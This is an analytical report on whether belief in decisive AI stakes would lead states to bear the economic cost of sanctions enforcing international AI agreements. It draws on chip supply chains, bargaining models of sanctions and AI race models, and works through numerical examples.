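# Would belief in decisive AI stakes make states pay to enforce AI agreements?

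## The question and what a reader needs to know first

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or technology that one government imposes on another because of something the other has done or may do. People who propose international limits on artificial intelligence usually name sanctions as the penalty for breaking them. Sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them, and can hurt it badly when the target has a large economy.

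Suppose thirty states agree to cap the computing power any developer may use to train an AI model. (During training, a model acquires its abilities by processing enormous amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips.) Two years later, inspectors find that one of these states has let a company train a model with ten times the permitted computing power. Every producer of AI chips needs parts made in that state, and its consumers buy a large share of the other twenty-nine states' exports. The other governments can limit themselves to protest, or they can stop some of the trade and accept idle factories, higher prices and any retaliation.

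In this report, the Sender is the state or coalition that imposes sanctions, and the Target is the state that suffers them. A government's Stakes are how much it thinks it will gain or lose from the outcome of a dispute, whether or not it is right. Its Cost tolerance is the largest economic loss it will accept to get its way. The question is whether belief in decisive AI stakes would raise the Sender's Cost tolerance enough to make sanctions credible, and whether the same belief would lead the Target to endure the sanctions rather than give in.

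### Coercion and denial

Sanctions can work by coercion, which means changing the Target's decision by imposing a loss on it. The Sender makes a demand, penalizes refusal and promises to stop once the Target complies. A calculating Target complies if the loss is larger than its Stakes, provided it believes the promise. A government that expects the sanctions to continue either way gains nothing by complying. A tariff on the violator's cars is purely coercive. Cars aren't used to train AI models, so the tariff can work only by persuading the Target's leaders to comply.

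Denial means depriving the Target of what it needs to continue, whatever it decides. A ban on selling chipmaking machines to a violator can slow its AI programme even if its leaders would rather lose half their exports than stop. The Target can defeat denial through substitution, by stockpiling, smuggling, renting the same computing power in another country, or learning to make the denied goods itself.

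One measure can do both jobs, and current US policy on chips for China shows how hard they are to separate. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer on 20 November 2026 that Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under licence. He added that China was ordering few of them while it built its own chips, and that it was "probably many years behind" in doing so, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Four days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened the rules again, this time also for data centres outside China where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The limit therefore seems to restrict what China, the Target in this case, can buy, and China is working on a substitute. Bessent defends the policy and gave no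 figures for his estimate of "many years".

### Who makes AI chips

Very few companies can make the hardware that advanced AI needs, and they sit in a handful of countries:

- Nvidia, in the United States, designs the most widely used AI chips.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them, along with nearly all competing designs at the leading edge.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon.
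- SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States, make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor.
- Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, and Tokyo Electron in Japan, supply most of the other critical machines.

China depends on this chain and also has leverage over it. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and precision machinery, and it is one of the largest customers of nearly every company on the list.

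Concentration makes denial possible, but it also means that no single government can carry it out alone. The United States controls some of the American parts inside ASML's machines, but not ASML's exports. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, rejected a US bill that would tighten restrictions on sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China during a visit to Beijing in late November 2026. He said export controls are for the Netherlands to decide, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language summary of South China Morning Post reporting.

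The US government has tried to build a coalition around the chain. Pax Silica, a US-led initiative begun in December 2025, aims to reduce what the State Department calls "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers who could use that reliance as leverage. The US-funded broadcaster VOA (2026) reported that on 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration promising joint action against economic coercion and against theft or smuggling of sensitive AI technology. The partners are the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the Netherlands, home of ASML, nor Taiwan, home of TSMC, signed.

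### What sanctions would cost the Sender

A Sender loses money in several ways. Its exporters lose a customer and its manufacturers lose a supplier, and a missing part worth a few dollars can stop a production line worth millions. The Target also retaliates against firms that obey the Sender's rules. On 30 November 2026 the US State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative jointly warned companies that, under new regulations, China may seize the Chinese assets of firms that comply with American sanctions or export controls, and may bar some managers from entering or leaving the country. Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026) reports the Chinese commerce ministry's reply that the regulations aim at no particular country and that the United States has itself used export controls and sanctions for years. It also reports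 US officials' complaints that China has not eased supplies of rare earths as it promised in the trade truce of October 2025, which expires on 10 January 2027.

Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the United States about 3.3% of GDP in the first year and the world about 5%. A war would cost the United States about 6.7% in the first year and the world about 10%. With US GDP at roughly $30 trillion, the US would lose about $1 trillion in a blockade and about $2 trillion in a war. Both estimates include broken trade and a shock to financial markets as well as the loss of Taiwanese chips, so they overstate the effect of a cut in chip supplies alone.

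The best-known estimate for Europe is for Germany, the EU's largest economy. In *What if? The Effects of a Hard Decoupling from China on the German Economy*, Baqaee, Hinz, Moll and colleagues (2024) modelled a sudden end to trade with China. They put the initial loss at around 5% of output, about as deep as Germany's slump in the 2009 financial crisis, and the lasting loss at around 1.5%. The lasting loss is smaller because firms find other suppliers and customers over time. A gradual break is therefore much cheaper than an abrupt one, which is a problem for a Sender that wants to act fast.

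A loss of several per cent of GDP is large. The US economy shrank by roughly 2.5% in 2009, its worst year in decades. Sanctions that cost the Sender a tenth of one per cent of GDP are far cheaper, so a government's readiness to pay for them is weak evidence of whether it would pay for a rupture with China.

### Two beliefs that could raise the price a government will pay

The *dominance belief* is the belief that whoever leads in AI gains a lasting, decisive advantage over rivals. It has two parts, and a person can accept one without the other. The first is that AI ability produces economic and military power on a scale that other technologies do not match. The second is that the lead lasts, because the leader uses its AI to build better AI or because followers cannot copy it in time. Writers on the subject call the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough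 for one state to impose its preferred outcomes on all others and keep doing so.

US President Donald Trump has voiced this belief. In September 2026 he declared that whoever wins the AI race will gain a decisive global advantage, as paraphrased in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* (Innocent, 2026), an article in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports him saying that the main thing in the AI race is to beat China. Bessent more mildly calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using in cyberattacks. That is a reason to stay ahead, but not a claim that the winner takes everything.

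The *catastrophe belief* is that prohibited AI development risks disaster for everyone, including the developer. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, published an essay on superintelligence, by which he meant AI far beyond human ability. According to VOA, he found it "hard to imagine a world where humanity maintains control" over a system a thousand times more capable than people in every field. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence", or SI, to mean AI in general.) Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, shared the essay and called for a ban on superintelligence. National leaders have been more guarded. At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with some bad elements that need care, and Xi Jinping, China's president, asked that it always remain under human control.

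How much could such beliefs matter? Take a government that weighs expected gains against expected losses. Let *S* be its Stakes, and let *Δp* be the amount by which sanctions raise the chance that the Target complies. The most this government should be willing to lose is

Cost tolerance = *Δp* × *S*

If sanctions cost 3.3% of GDP, the blockade figure, and raise the chance of compliance by ten percentage points, they are worth imposing only if the value of compliance, *S*, exceeds 33% of a year's GDP (3.3 divided by 0.10). Hardly any trade dispute comes near that. But a government that expects noncompliance to bring permanent subordination to a rival, or a disaster that kills a large part of its population, would put *S* far above that. This is the whole case for thinking that AI could make states pay for enforcement they would otherwise refuse.

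The difficulty lies in *Δp*. Under coercion, it depends on the Target's Stakes, and a Target that holds the dominance belief thinks conceding would mean giving up the same prize the Sender fears losing. The belief therefore raises *S* and lowers *Δp*. This resembles the sanctions paradox, the political scientist Daniel Drezner's finding that states are most willing to sanction adversaries, even though adversaries concede least. Under denial, *Δp* depends much less on the Target's resolve and much more on whether it can find substitutes.

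The effect of the catastrophe belief depends heavily on who holds it. If the Target's leaders share it, they have little reason to break the agreement, since they would be among the victims. The hard case is when the Sender holds the belief but the Target thinks the danger is exaggerated or that its own engineers can manage it. The Sender may then tolerate very high costs, while the Target sees mostly profit or security in the same training run.

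There is already some reason to doubt that strong words about the AI race come with a high Cost tolerance. After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent insisted that the United States did not want to decouple from the Chinese economy and needed only to "de-risk". On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the United States was pursuing the "strangulation of China" but insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Both men were speaking in peacetime, before another summit, and nobody had broken an AI agreement. Their statements show what costs officials want to accept now, but officials might accept different costs after a violation.

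### What exists as of early December 2026

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their regular trade talks, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026), but it produced a standing dialogue and a plan for a communication channel for AI incidents.

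The two governments published matching paragraphs about this, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and had announced that both sides would use the new term, but the Chinese State Council wrote "AI Dialogue". Neither paragraph defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out at the time that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

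Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the purpose was to prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. He also warned listeners to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Days later, VOA reported, citing Reuters, that the alert mechanism was still not operational and that the two sides relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials.

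The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November did not visibly change this. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, records Xi's call for better communication on AI safety risks but does not mention the channel. Bessent announced the next day that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, and neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observes. By 3 December neither government had announced a working channel. Trump and Xi meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

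None of these arrangements limits AI training or carries a penalty. The Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention, the only international AI treaty that binds its parties, does neither. States report to a conference of the parties, and the text provides for no sanctions. The European Union's AI Act imposes fines, but on companies rather than states. A treaty with penalties also looks unlikely while Trump is in office. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), he told the leaders in Shenzhen, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation," and has often argued that international rules could hold the United States back against China.

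### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody can observe what governments would give up to enforce an AI agreement until one exists, a major power breaks it and its partners respond. Until then, the evidence has to come from related cases and from theory.

Formal models from economics and political science show what happens when Stakes rise on one side or both, but they can't be used to measure how large anyone's Stakes are. Statistics on past sanctions cover hundreds of episodes, but few involve sanctions against an economy as large as China's or America's. In surveys and experiments, researchers can change a belief in one group and not in another, which is impossible with historical cases, but participants don't lose their jobs if they choose sanctions.

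Four historical cases fill in part of the rest. Sanctions against states that sought nuclear weapons had the most similar stakes, because both sides thought national survival might be involved. Europe's break with Russian energy after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows rich democracies accepting a visible economic loss. The American controls on chip exports involve the relevant technology and rival, but they enforce a unilateral policy rather than an agreement. China's response to those controls is the closest we have to a record of how a major power behaves when others try to deny it AI.

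## Bargaining models: why higher stakes on both sides can cancel out

Higher Stakes raise a Sender's Cost tolerance, but if the Target's Stakes rise too, sanctions are less likely to make the Target comply. Political scientists and economists use bargaining models to work out how far these effects offset each other. In these models, each side chooses its move by predicting how the other will respond.

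### Drezner's model

The sanctions paradox comes from a model of this kind. Drezner (1999) opens *The Sanctions Paradox* with two cases from the early 1990s in which a friendly state gave way over a much smaller loss than a hostile state endured. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, UN sanctions cost it roughly half of its pre-war national product, but it gave up no Kuwaiti territory until a US-led coalition drove its army out. At about the same time, the US government withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel and demanded that it stop building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the June 1992 election. His successor, Yitzhak Rabin, agreed to the freeze that August.

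Drezner explains the difference by how much future conflict each side expects. In the book's theoretical chapter, *A model of economic coercion*, he treats each government as a single rational decision-maker. The Sender moves first. It can leave matters alone or make a demand and threaten to cut off trade, aid or finance. The Target then concedes, in whole or in part, or refuses. If it refuses, the Sender either backs down or carries out the threat. Drezner calls the second outcome deadlock, in which the exchange is broken off and both sides lose money.

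Each government cares about the income it would lose in a deadlock. It also cares about its position in later disputes, because conceding gives the other side leverage and makes the government look likely to yield again. This second concern is small for allies, who expect few such disputes, and larger for adversaries, who expect many.

A version simpler than Drezner's own shows how this works. Suppose deadlock costs the Sender *a* and the Target *b*. Each government adds to its own gain or loss a weight *λ* times the difference between its own result and the other side's. Between close allies *λ* is near zero, and between adversaries it is large. In deadlock the Sender's payoff is

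−*a* + *λ*(*b* − *a*)

and it will carry out its threat only if this is better than the zero it gets by doing nothing. Let *a* be 10 and *b* be 30. With *λ* at 0 the payoff is −10, so the threat is empty. With *λ* at 1 it is +10. The Sender has lost just as much money, but it now attaches value to its rival's having lost more.

The Target compares deadlock with conceding. Conceding something worth *x* costs it *x* and also gives *x* to the Sender, so the Target falls behind by 2*x*. The largest concession it will make to escape deadlock is therefore

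*x* = [*b* + *λ*(*b* − *a*)] / (1 + 2*λ*)

With the same costs, this is 30 when *λ* is 0, about 17 when *λ* is 1, and close to 10 when *λ* is very large. Expecting more conflict makes the Sender more willing to act and the Target less willing to yield, even though neither side's trade losses have changed.

Drezner predicts four outcomes from this. A Sender threatens an ally only if the Target would lose far more than the Sender, and it then wins significant concessions. It threatens an adversary even when the two would lose nearly the same amount, and it then wins minor concessions. If the adversary would lose much more, the concessions are moderate. When the Sender's demand is non-negotiable, the two may stay in deadlock, since the Target can't concede only part of it. A cap on training compute allows some partial concessions (a violator might admit inspectors or shrink its next training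 run), whereas a ban on a particular system allows almost none.

### How well the model has held up

Drezner tested the model with regressions on episodes from a database that Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott had compiled, and the results supported both halves of the paradox. He then studied Russia's dealings with the fourteen other former Soviet republics in the 1990s. Russia had economic levers over them and made the same formal demands of all of them, so differences in its demands can't explain why some conceded and others didn't. Russia coerced its adversaries more often than its allies, and at greater cost to itself, but the allies conceded far more. Drezner coded each case by yes-or-no conditions, and the combination that always went with significant concessions was a low expectation of conflict and no military threat. He acknowledges that the method is sensitive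 to coding errors, and with so few cases, one miscoded country could change the result.

He also compares US pressure on South Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme in the mid-1970s with US pressure on North Korea to do the same in the early 1990s. By his reckoning, refusing would have harmed both countries about equally. South Korea gave in to private threats. North Korea wouldn't accept the full demand without compensation, which the Clinton administration provided.

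One objection is that nobody can observe expected conflict directly. Drezner uses alignment as a stand-in, which works for formal allies and long-standing enemies, but he concedes that for pairs in between it is easy to choose the label after seeing the outcome. The United States and China trade heavily and also plan for war with each other, but Drezner grouped China with North Korea and Cuba, among the states that see the US as a threat and so concede less.

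A harder problem is that sanctions may change the expectations the model takes as given. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to Russian pressure on the same republics in the 2000s. Russia still used sanctions widely, but they worked considerably less well than in the 1990s, and the model's predictions were less accurate. They tentatively suggest that Russia's neighbours had responded to its earlier successes by diversifying their trade and energy supplies. If they are right, a Sender that uses its leverage over chips in a small dispute will have less of it in a large one.

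Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, doubt that governments in sanctions disputes watch each other as closely as bargaining models require. They derived six predictions from a game in which the Sender doesn't know whether the Target is tough or weak enough to give in once sanctions begin. They found little support for these predictions in several hundred threats. For example, the game implies that a Sender that cares more should succeed more often, but threats over security issues succeeded less often than others. However, security disputes usually matter a great deal to the Target too, and Morgan and Kobayashi didn't control for that in this comparison. The result would also be expected if higher Stakes on both sides worked against each other.

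Their results on alliances only partly fit Drezner's predictions. States more often threaten countries whose alliances differ from their own, as he predicts. But sanctions already in force were less successful against countries whose alliances resembled the Sender's, where he predicts more success. Drezner could reply that the friendly Targets willing to concede had already done so under threat, so only the stubborn ones were sanctioned. The same data offer little support for that reply, because threats weren't more successful against countries with similar alliances either.

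### An illustration: tripling the Stakes

Drezner's model is about expected conflict in general. The simple example below, which uses made-up numbers, shows the effect of higher stakes more clearly.

A Target has broken an agreement, and continuing the violation is worth *V* to it. The Sender knows only that *V* is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 100. Sanctions would cost the Target 40, so it complies if *V* is below 40, which has a probability of 0.4. Compliance is worth 50 to the Sender, and the sanctions would cost it 30.

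- **Original Stakes.** The Sender's expected gain is 0.4 × 50 = 20. That is less than 30, so it doesn't impose sanctions.
- **Only the Sender's Stakes triple.** Compliance is now worth 150 and is as likely as before. The expected gain is 60, and the Sender imposes sanctions.
- **Both sides' Stakes triple.** *V* now lies between 0 and 300. The Target still complies only if *V* is below 40, so the probability falls to 40/300, or about 13%. The expected gain is 0.133 × 150 = 20, and the Sender again does nothing.

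The expected gain in this example is the Sender's Cost tolerance. If the Sender's Stakes grow by a factor *m* and the Target's by a factor *n*, the gain is 20 × *m*/*n*. If both governments came to think the dispute a hundred times more important, the gain would still be 20, and the Sender would still refuse to pay 30. It would pay 30 only if *m* were at least 1.5 times *n*.

So far the sanctions have worked only by coercion. Suppose they also work by denial, so that if the Target refuses, they still slow its project enough to save the Sender 15% of its Stakes. At the original Stakes, this adds 0.6 × 0.15 × 50 = 4.5 to the gain, for a total of 24.5, which is still too little for the Sender to impose the sanctions. When both sides' Stakes triple, refusal is more likely and the saving is larger, so denial adds 0.867 × 0.15 × 150 = 19.5. The total is then 39.5, which is enough for the Sender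 to impose them.

| Whose Stakes triple | Chance of compliance | Gain from coercion alone | Gain with denial | Does the Sender pay 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 40% | 20 | 24.5 | No |
| The Sender's only | 40% | 60 | 73.5 | Yes |
| The Target's only | 13% | 6.7 | 13.2 | No |
| Both | 13% | 20 | 39.5 | Only with denial |

If both sides' Stakes grow by the same factor *k*, the gain with denial is 17 + 7.5*k*, which passes 30 when *k* is about 1.7. When *k* is 10, the gain is 92, of which coercion still supplies only 20. So when two governments both believe a dispute is hugely important, the Sender's Cost tolerance rises because of what the sanctions physically prevent, not because the Target is more likely to back down. Similarly, in Drezner's model an adversary will accept deadlock because it values the rival's losses themselves, with or without a concession.

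Whether a given belief about AI raises both sides' Stakes or only the Sender's is therefore the key question for coercion, but it matters much less for denial.

### Which assumptions matter

The exact cancellation depends on what the Sender believes about *V*, and the example assumed that every value was equally likely. If the Sender instead expects most Targets to care a moderate amount and few to care very little, so that *V* follows a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20, tripling everyone's Stakes cuts the gain from coercion from about 15 to about 5. If the Sender thinks low values are the most common (an exponential distribution with a mean of 50), tripling the Stakes raises the gain from about 28 to about 35, and coercion alone becomes worth 30. Shared high Stakes can therefore favour coercion, but only if the Sender sees a good chance that the Target secretly doesn't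 care much, which is an odd thing to believe about a major power that has just openly broken an AI agreement.

That Target had presumably also considered sanctions before it acted. Drezner (2003) argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that a Target that prefers conceding to suffering sanctions will usually concede while they are still only a threat, so most successes should happen before sanctions are imposed. Hovi, Huseby and Sprinz argue in *When Do (Imposed) Economic Sanctions Work?* that imposed sanctions can work only if the Target first made a mistake and the sanctions correct it. The Target may have underestimated the damage, doubted that the Sender would act, or believed that the sanctions would be imposed and kept in place whatever it did.

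In the example, a well-informed violator therefore has a *V* above 40 and will never comply. The Sender then gains only the 15% it saves through denial, which is 7.5 at the original Stakes and 22.5 when they triple. Both are below 30, and the Stakes would have to be four times the original before the Sender paid. The example's 39.5 is therefore too high unless the Target has misjudged something.

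The third mistake on that list is hard to avoid for a Sender that relies on denial. Eaton and Engers showed in a game-theoretic model that sanctions that harm both sides can still extract concessions if they depend on what the Target does next. But a Sender that benefits from slowing the Target's AI programme has a reason to keep the sanctions after the Target complies. The more it gains from denial, the less credible its promise to lift them. A Sender could reduce this problem by splitting its measures, for example by tying tariffs to compliance and announcing that chip controls will stay.

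### The costs aren't fixed

In the example the Sender pays 30 whether or not the Target complies. If a Target that complied did so at once and trade then resumed, the Sender would pay only when the Target refused. After that expected cost, the Sender would come out 2 ahead at the original Stakes but 6 behind when both sides' Stakes triple, because the Target would refuse more often. With denial added, the Sender would be 6.5 ahead at the original Stakes and 13.5 ahead with tripled Stakes. Higher shared Stakes would then make pure coercion worse for the Sender instead of leaving it unchanged, but they would still make sanctions with denial more attractive.

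A Sender with higher Stakes might also choose harsher sanctions. Suppose it triples the sanctions, so that they cost the Target 120 and the Sender 90. If both sides' Stakes have also tripled, the chance of compliance returns to 40% and the gain is 60, still less than the Sender's cost. The result is the same because the Stakes, the gain and the costs have all tripled. Escalation helps only if it raises the Target's cost by a larger factor than the Sender's.

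The best argument against the cancellation is probably that the Target doubts how long the sanctions will last. If it expects the Sender to give up halfway through, it counts a loss of 20 instead of 40 and complies only 20% of the time. A Sender that visibly believes its future is at stake looks less likely to give up. In *Costly Interference*, which models sanctions partly as a war of attrition (a contest in which both sides bear costs until one gives up), higher costs to the Sender go together with a higher chance that the Target gives in. If the Target's expected loss rises from 20 back to 40 as both sides' Stakes triple, the gain from coercion doubles from 10 to 20, still short of the 30 that would match the tripled Stakes. This improvement can happen only once, because the Target's expected loss can't keep rising after it expects the sanctions to last their full length.

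The Target's government can also shift the harm from sanctions onto other people. Davis (2019), in *Targeted Sanctions and Redistribution*, models a ruler who cares more about an elite than about everyone else and can tax the rest of the population to compensate the elite, with some money lost along the way. If nothing is lost, sanctions aimed at the elite work no better than sanctions on the whole economy, and worse if they do less total damage. They work better the more money is lost in the transfers. Davis's example is the export bans on North Korea from late 2016, which hurt the regime because most North Koreans earned their living in informal markets that it couldn't easily tax. A major power with a working tax system and state banks can much more easily protect the people who matter to it. If this halves the loss that the Target's leaders feel, the gain when both sides' Stakes triple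 falls from 39.5 to 31. All of the decline comes from coercion, because a shortage of chips slows an AI programme even if the government compensates everyone who is angry about it.

### Governments aren't single actors

Drezner's opening case fits the assumption of unitary governments poorly. Shamir refused to give way on the settlements in return for the loan guarantees, and Israeli voters replaced him. An election can therefore change a democratic Target's *V* overnight, and sanctions may work by making an election more likely. In other countries, sanctions can help leaders keep power. Drezner describes how the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević used the UN embargo to give scarce goods to friendly firms and deprive his political rivals of them. He also notes that pressure can push moderates out of a ruling coalition and leave hardliners in charge. He found that weak regimes sometimes gave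 in and sometimes hardened, with no reliable pattern.

The Sender, which the model treats as a single actor, would usually be a coalition. Drezner's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* summarizes earlier statistical tests as finding that cooperation among Senders had either no relationship with success or a negative one. Those tests mostly concern whether the Target gave in. Denial relies more directly on cooperation, since a violator needs only one willing supplier. Every member also benefits from slowing the violator whether or not it contributes, so each has a reason to leave the burden to the others.

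In the example, a little slippage is enough to make denial not worth its cost. With both sides' Stakes tripled, suppose one supplier keeps selling and the share of its Stakes that the coalition saves by denial falls from 15% to 7%. The gain drops from 39.5 to 29.1, just under the cost of 30, so the remaining members would do better to stop.

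## Models of an AI race: belief in a winning lead and belief in shared catastrophe

If governments expect whoever builds the prohibited AI system to dominate everyone else, both governments' Stakes rise, because one side's gain is the other's loss. If they expect the system to escape human control, only the Sender's Stakes rise, because both sides would lose and the builder has less to gain as the danger grows.

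### How a shared risk separates the Stakes

Suppose a Target can break an agreement by building a prohibited AI system. If all goes well, it gains 100 and the Sender, now the weaker power, loses 100. With probability *r* the project ends in a catastrophe that costs each of them 1,000. If nobody builds, both get zero. Then

Target's value of violating = 100(1 − *r*) − 1,000*r* = 100 − 1,100*r*

Sender's Stakes in stopping it = 100(1 − *r*) + 1,000*r* = 100 + 900*r*

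| Chance of catastrophe | Target's value | Sender's Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1% | 89 | 109 |
| 5% | 45 | 145 |
| 10% | −10 | 190 |

The top row shows the dominance belief alone. A larger prize raises both numbers equally, which in the previous section's example left coercion no more attractive. Each percentage point of shared catastrophe risk lowers the Target's value by 11 and raises the Sender's Stakes by 9. In the previous section's example, the Sender chooses coercion only once its Stakes have grown 1.5 times as much as the Target's. If that threshold applies here, a shared risk of about 2% is enough.

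The Target's value from building falls to zero at *r* = 1/11 (about 9%). Above that, a Target that accepts the estimate wouldn't build even if nobody punished it. The break-even point depends on how large the loss from catastrophe is relative to the prize. If each side lost only 200 in a catastrophe, the Target would keep building until *r* reached one third.

All of these numbers are beliefs, and they can affect what states do even if they are wrong. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is technically possible, because the leader would have to reduce a rival's retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, to a tolerable level. But they think rivals who fear such an advantage might still attack to prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that believers in dominance overrate the prize, because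 a race raises the risk of outcomes in which no group of humans holds the advantage. They conclude that governments should modestly lower the benefits they expect from racing, which in the example would reduce both the prize and the break-even risk.

### Who believes what

The two governments can have different estimates of *r*. The next table uses 1% for a government that mainly sees a prize and 10% for one that mainly fears catastrophe. The Target's value and the Sender's Stakes each depend on that government's own estimate.

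| Sender believes in | Target believes in | Target's value | Sender's Stakes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Dominance | 89 | 109 | The Sender is willing to pay, the Target to endure |
| Catastrophe | Catastrophe | −10 | 190 | The Target complies unless it expects others to cheat |
| Dominance | Catastrophe | −10 | 109 | The Target complies, and the Sender is the likelier violator |
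| Catastrophe | Dominance | 89 | 190 | The Sender is willing to pay more, the Target to endure as much as before |

In the last row, the hard case for enforcement, the Sender's Cost tolerance is about 74% higher than it would be if it shared the Target's view (190 rather than 109). But the Target will still resist any loss below 89, as it would against a Sender that didn't fear catastrophe. Even a Sender that thought catastrophe as likely as not, with Stakes of 550, would face the same resistance. Fear can make the Sender willing to impose harsher sanctions or cut off chips for longer, but it doesn't make the Target more willing to give in to a sanction of a given size.

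The Target becomes readier to stop when its own estimate of the risk rises. If it came to believe the risk was 5%, a loss of 45 would be enough to stop it, and at 8% a loss of 12 would be enough. Small sanctions can therefore work when the two governments nearly agree about the danger, but sanctions may not work at all when they don't. A frightened Sender should be willing to put great effort into providing evidence, for example by sharing test results or letting the Target's scientists examine a system that misbehaved.

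The Target has a reason to distrust such evidence if the Sender is ahead. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A US government that called for a halt would also be asking China to stay seven months behind, and Chinese officials would wonder whether it cared about the halt itself or about keeping its lead.

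*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats this mismatch as the only likely source of violations. It argues that people who imagine a defector are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. That corresponds to the 5% row above, in which violating is worth 45. It says a coalition could change the sceptic's calculation by making clear that it would treat any attempt as a threat to its members' lives and would use force if necessary. But its example coalition includes the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, and a coalition with both leading AI powers could enforce almost any agreement. If one of them is the violator, the coalition loses a large part of its economic weight and its members lose a large part of their trade.

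### The Sender can also build

Instead of imposing sanctions, the Sender can respond to a violation by leaving the agreement and building the system itself. Its preference depends on whether it believes in a winning lead or in shared catastrophe.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are already racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Whoever deploys first pays an investment cost *I* and, with probability *π*, gets a safe system worth *V*. Otherwise both sides suffer a catastrophe costing *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

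First to deploy: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Other side: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. If *π* is 0.9, *I* is 10 and *D* is 1,000, deploying beats waiting when *V* exceeds about 11, but it has a positive expected value only when *V* exceeds about 122. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". With *V* at 50, deploying first has an expected value of −65 and waiting for the rival to deploy has an expected value of −100, so a rational government deploys even though it expects a loss. A worse catastrophe widens this region because it raises only the upper limit.

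This seems to contradict the break-even point of 1/11, above which the Target stays out, but the two results assume different things about what the rival will do. Under an intact agreement nobody builds, so a violator creates a risk that wouldn't otherwise exist, whereas Tan assumes that the rival will deploy in any case. Tan draws the same contrast with a model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon of RAND, in which two states choose whether to race at all, and mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first.

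After a violation, the Sender is closer to Tan's situation. Take the 10% row of the first table. If the Sender does nothing, its expected loss is 190. If it joins the race with an even chance of winning, the gains and losses from winning and losing cancel and it is left with the expected cost of catastrophe, which is 100. So racing saves it 90. However, this assumes that a second project doesn't make catastrophe more likely. Suppose the race doubles the risk, because both sides cut corners:

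- A Sender that put the risk at 1% loses 109 by doing nothing and 20 by racing.
- A Sender that put it at 10% loses 190 by doing nothing and 200 by racing.

A Sender that holds the dominance belief therefore has an attractive alternative to sanctions. It may be willing to spend an enormous amount in response to an AI violation, but put nearly all of it into its own chips and data centres. Sanctions are of real use only to a Sender that thinks a race would be about as bad as a defeat.

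Even that Sender may be tempted to race if it trusts its own engineers more than the Target's. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and sets it at *D* times the difference in safety. If *D* is 1,000, a government that expects a 5% risk from its own project and a 10% risk from its rival's would add 50 to the value of going first. Fear of catastrophe supports enforcement only when the Sender fears every AI system, including its own.

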